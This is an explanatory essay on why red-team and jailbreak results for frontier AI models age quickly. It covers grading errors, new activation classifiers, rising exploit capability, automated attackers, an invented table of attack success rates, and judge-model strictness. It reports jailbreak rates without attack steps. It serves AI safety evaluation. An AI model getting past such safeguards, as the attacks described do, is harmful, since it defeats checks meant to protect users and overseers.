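Grading errors can account for part of a drop in a score. In its card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant on a standard collection of jailbreak prompts. Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* gives the scores as 0.976 for GPT-5.1 Instant and 0.878 for GPT-5.2 Instant, so the share of answers graded unsafe rose from 2.4% to 12.2%. OpenAI attributed part of the drop to grading errors and the rest to a real decline on some requests for illegal help.

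Safeguards outside the model also change. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's activations, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes safeguards fitted to each of the three models in the family. A jailbreak test of the previous product would not have covered any of these safeguards.

An old red-team result can become less reassuring even if the safeguard stays equally hard to break, because the model behind it may have become more dangerous. Infobae reports that in an internal OpenAI test on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. A company using Clymer and colleagues' uplift model would need new estimates of success and damage for GPT-6.2, even if attackers needed as many hours to jailbreak it as before.

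### How fast results age

These cases suggest that a new release usually makes a clean result on a frontier model outdated before a new attack does. About a year passed between Anthropic's public demonstration and the automated attack on its classifiers. By contrast, OpenAI published four sets of safety results for new or updated models between September 3 and November 17, 2026, in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the GPT-6.2 card. Few red teams could plan, run and write up an exercise in the time between two of these publications.

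Automation could favor either attackers or developers. It turns one laborious piece of research into a tool that unskilled attackers can run, and they need only one success. Developers can run the same tools first, on every version and with better access, but only if they know the tools exist, and a program they build themselves will miss some of what other programs find. Automation probably favors developers who test each release and keep watching their traffic, while those who test once and publish the result are worse off than before.

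A successful attack can stay informative after the version it broke is replaced. A company can fix the flaw in a hosted product, but until someone reruns the attack, it is safer to assume the next version has the same flaw.

### Separating a weaker model from a stronger attacker

To measure how quickly results age, evaluators would have to test old and new versions with old and new attackers. Here is an invented example with the success rates of two automated attackers:

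| | The version sold in June | The version sold in November |
|---|---|---|
| June's attacker | 4% | 3% |
| November's attacker | 9% | 7% |

The November version did better than the June version against both attackers. Comparing only the June test of the June version (4%) with the November test of the November version (7%) would wrongly suggest that the model got weaker. The left column shows that the attack success rate against the unchanged June version more than doubled within five months.

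Franco's comparison of the two Fable models fills only two of these four cells, because he used the older attacker on Fable 5 and the newer one on Fable 5.1. He says that running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would settle how much of the decline was real. He had already abandoned one of his attacks on Fable 5.1 because he ran out of credit, so outsiders may need money or free access to fill in such a table. They also need the old versions, and only the developer can keep those available with their original safeguards.

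The judging also has to stay fixed. An earlier version of Franco's study, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, reported that the strongest attack broke Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of requests and Fable 5 on 6.1%. It used three judge models, one of which accepted nearly every apparent success. With five judges and a stricter rule, the rates fell to 8.5% and 5.0%.

A test that never changes eventually stops being informative, because developers train against it and scores approach the maximum. OpenAI had to remove some prompts from the collection it used on GPT-5.2 because all its models handled them safely. In a useful series of tests, evaluators would therefore keep one set of attacks unchanged, hide another set from developers, and add an adaptive attacker with a fixed budget. They would update this attacker on announced dates, each time running the old and new versions on the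 same systems so that results stay comparable.

Parts of this exist. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that runs the same tests on many companies' models and keeps a live leaderboard. It measures how often models answer harmless requests as well as how often they refuse harmful ones, so a company can't improve its score just by refusing more. However, its adversarial tests use common techniques, which Franco's and OpenAI's results suggest leading models are learning to resist. OpenAI publishes its own results on its Safety Evaluations Hub, which Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* describes as a way to share safety measurements on an ongoing basis instead of only at launch.

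A few years of such data would show how much to trust an old result. If newer attackers did little better than older ones against unchanged systems, a year-old clean report would still be useful, and the main task would be to retest after each release. If their success rates doubled every few months, as in the invented table, a buyer or regulator should not treat a clean report from last spring as evidence of current security, even for a product that hasn't changed.
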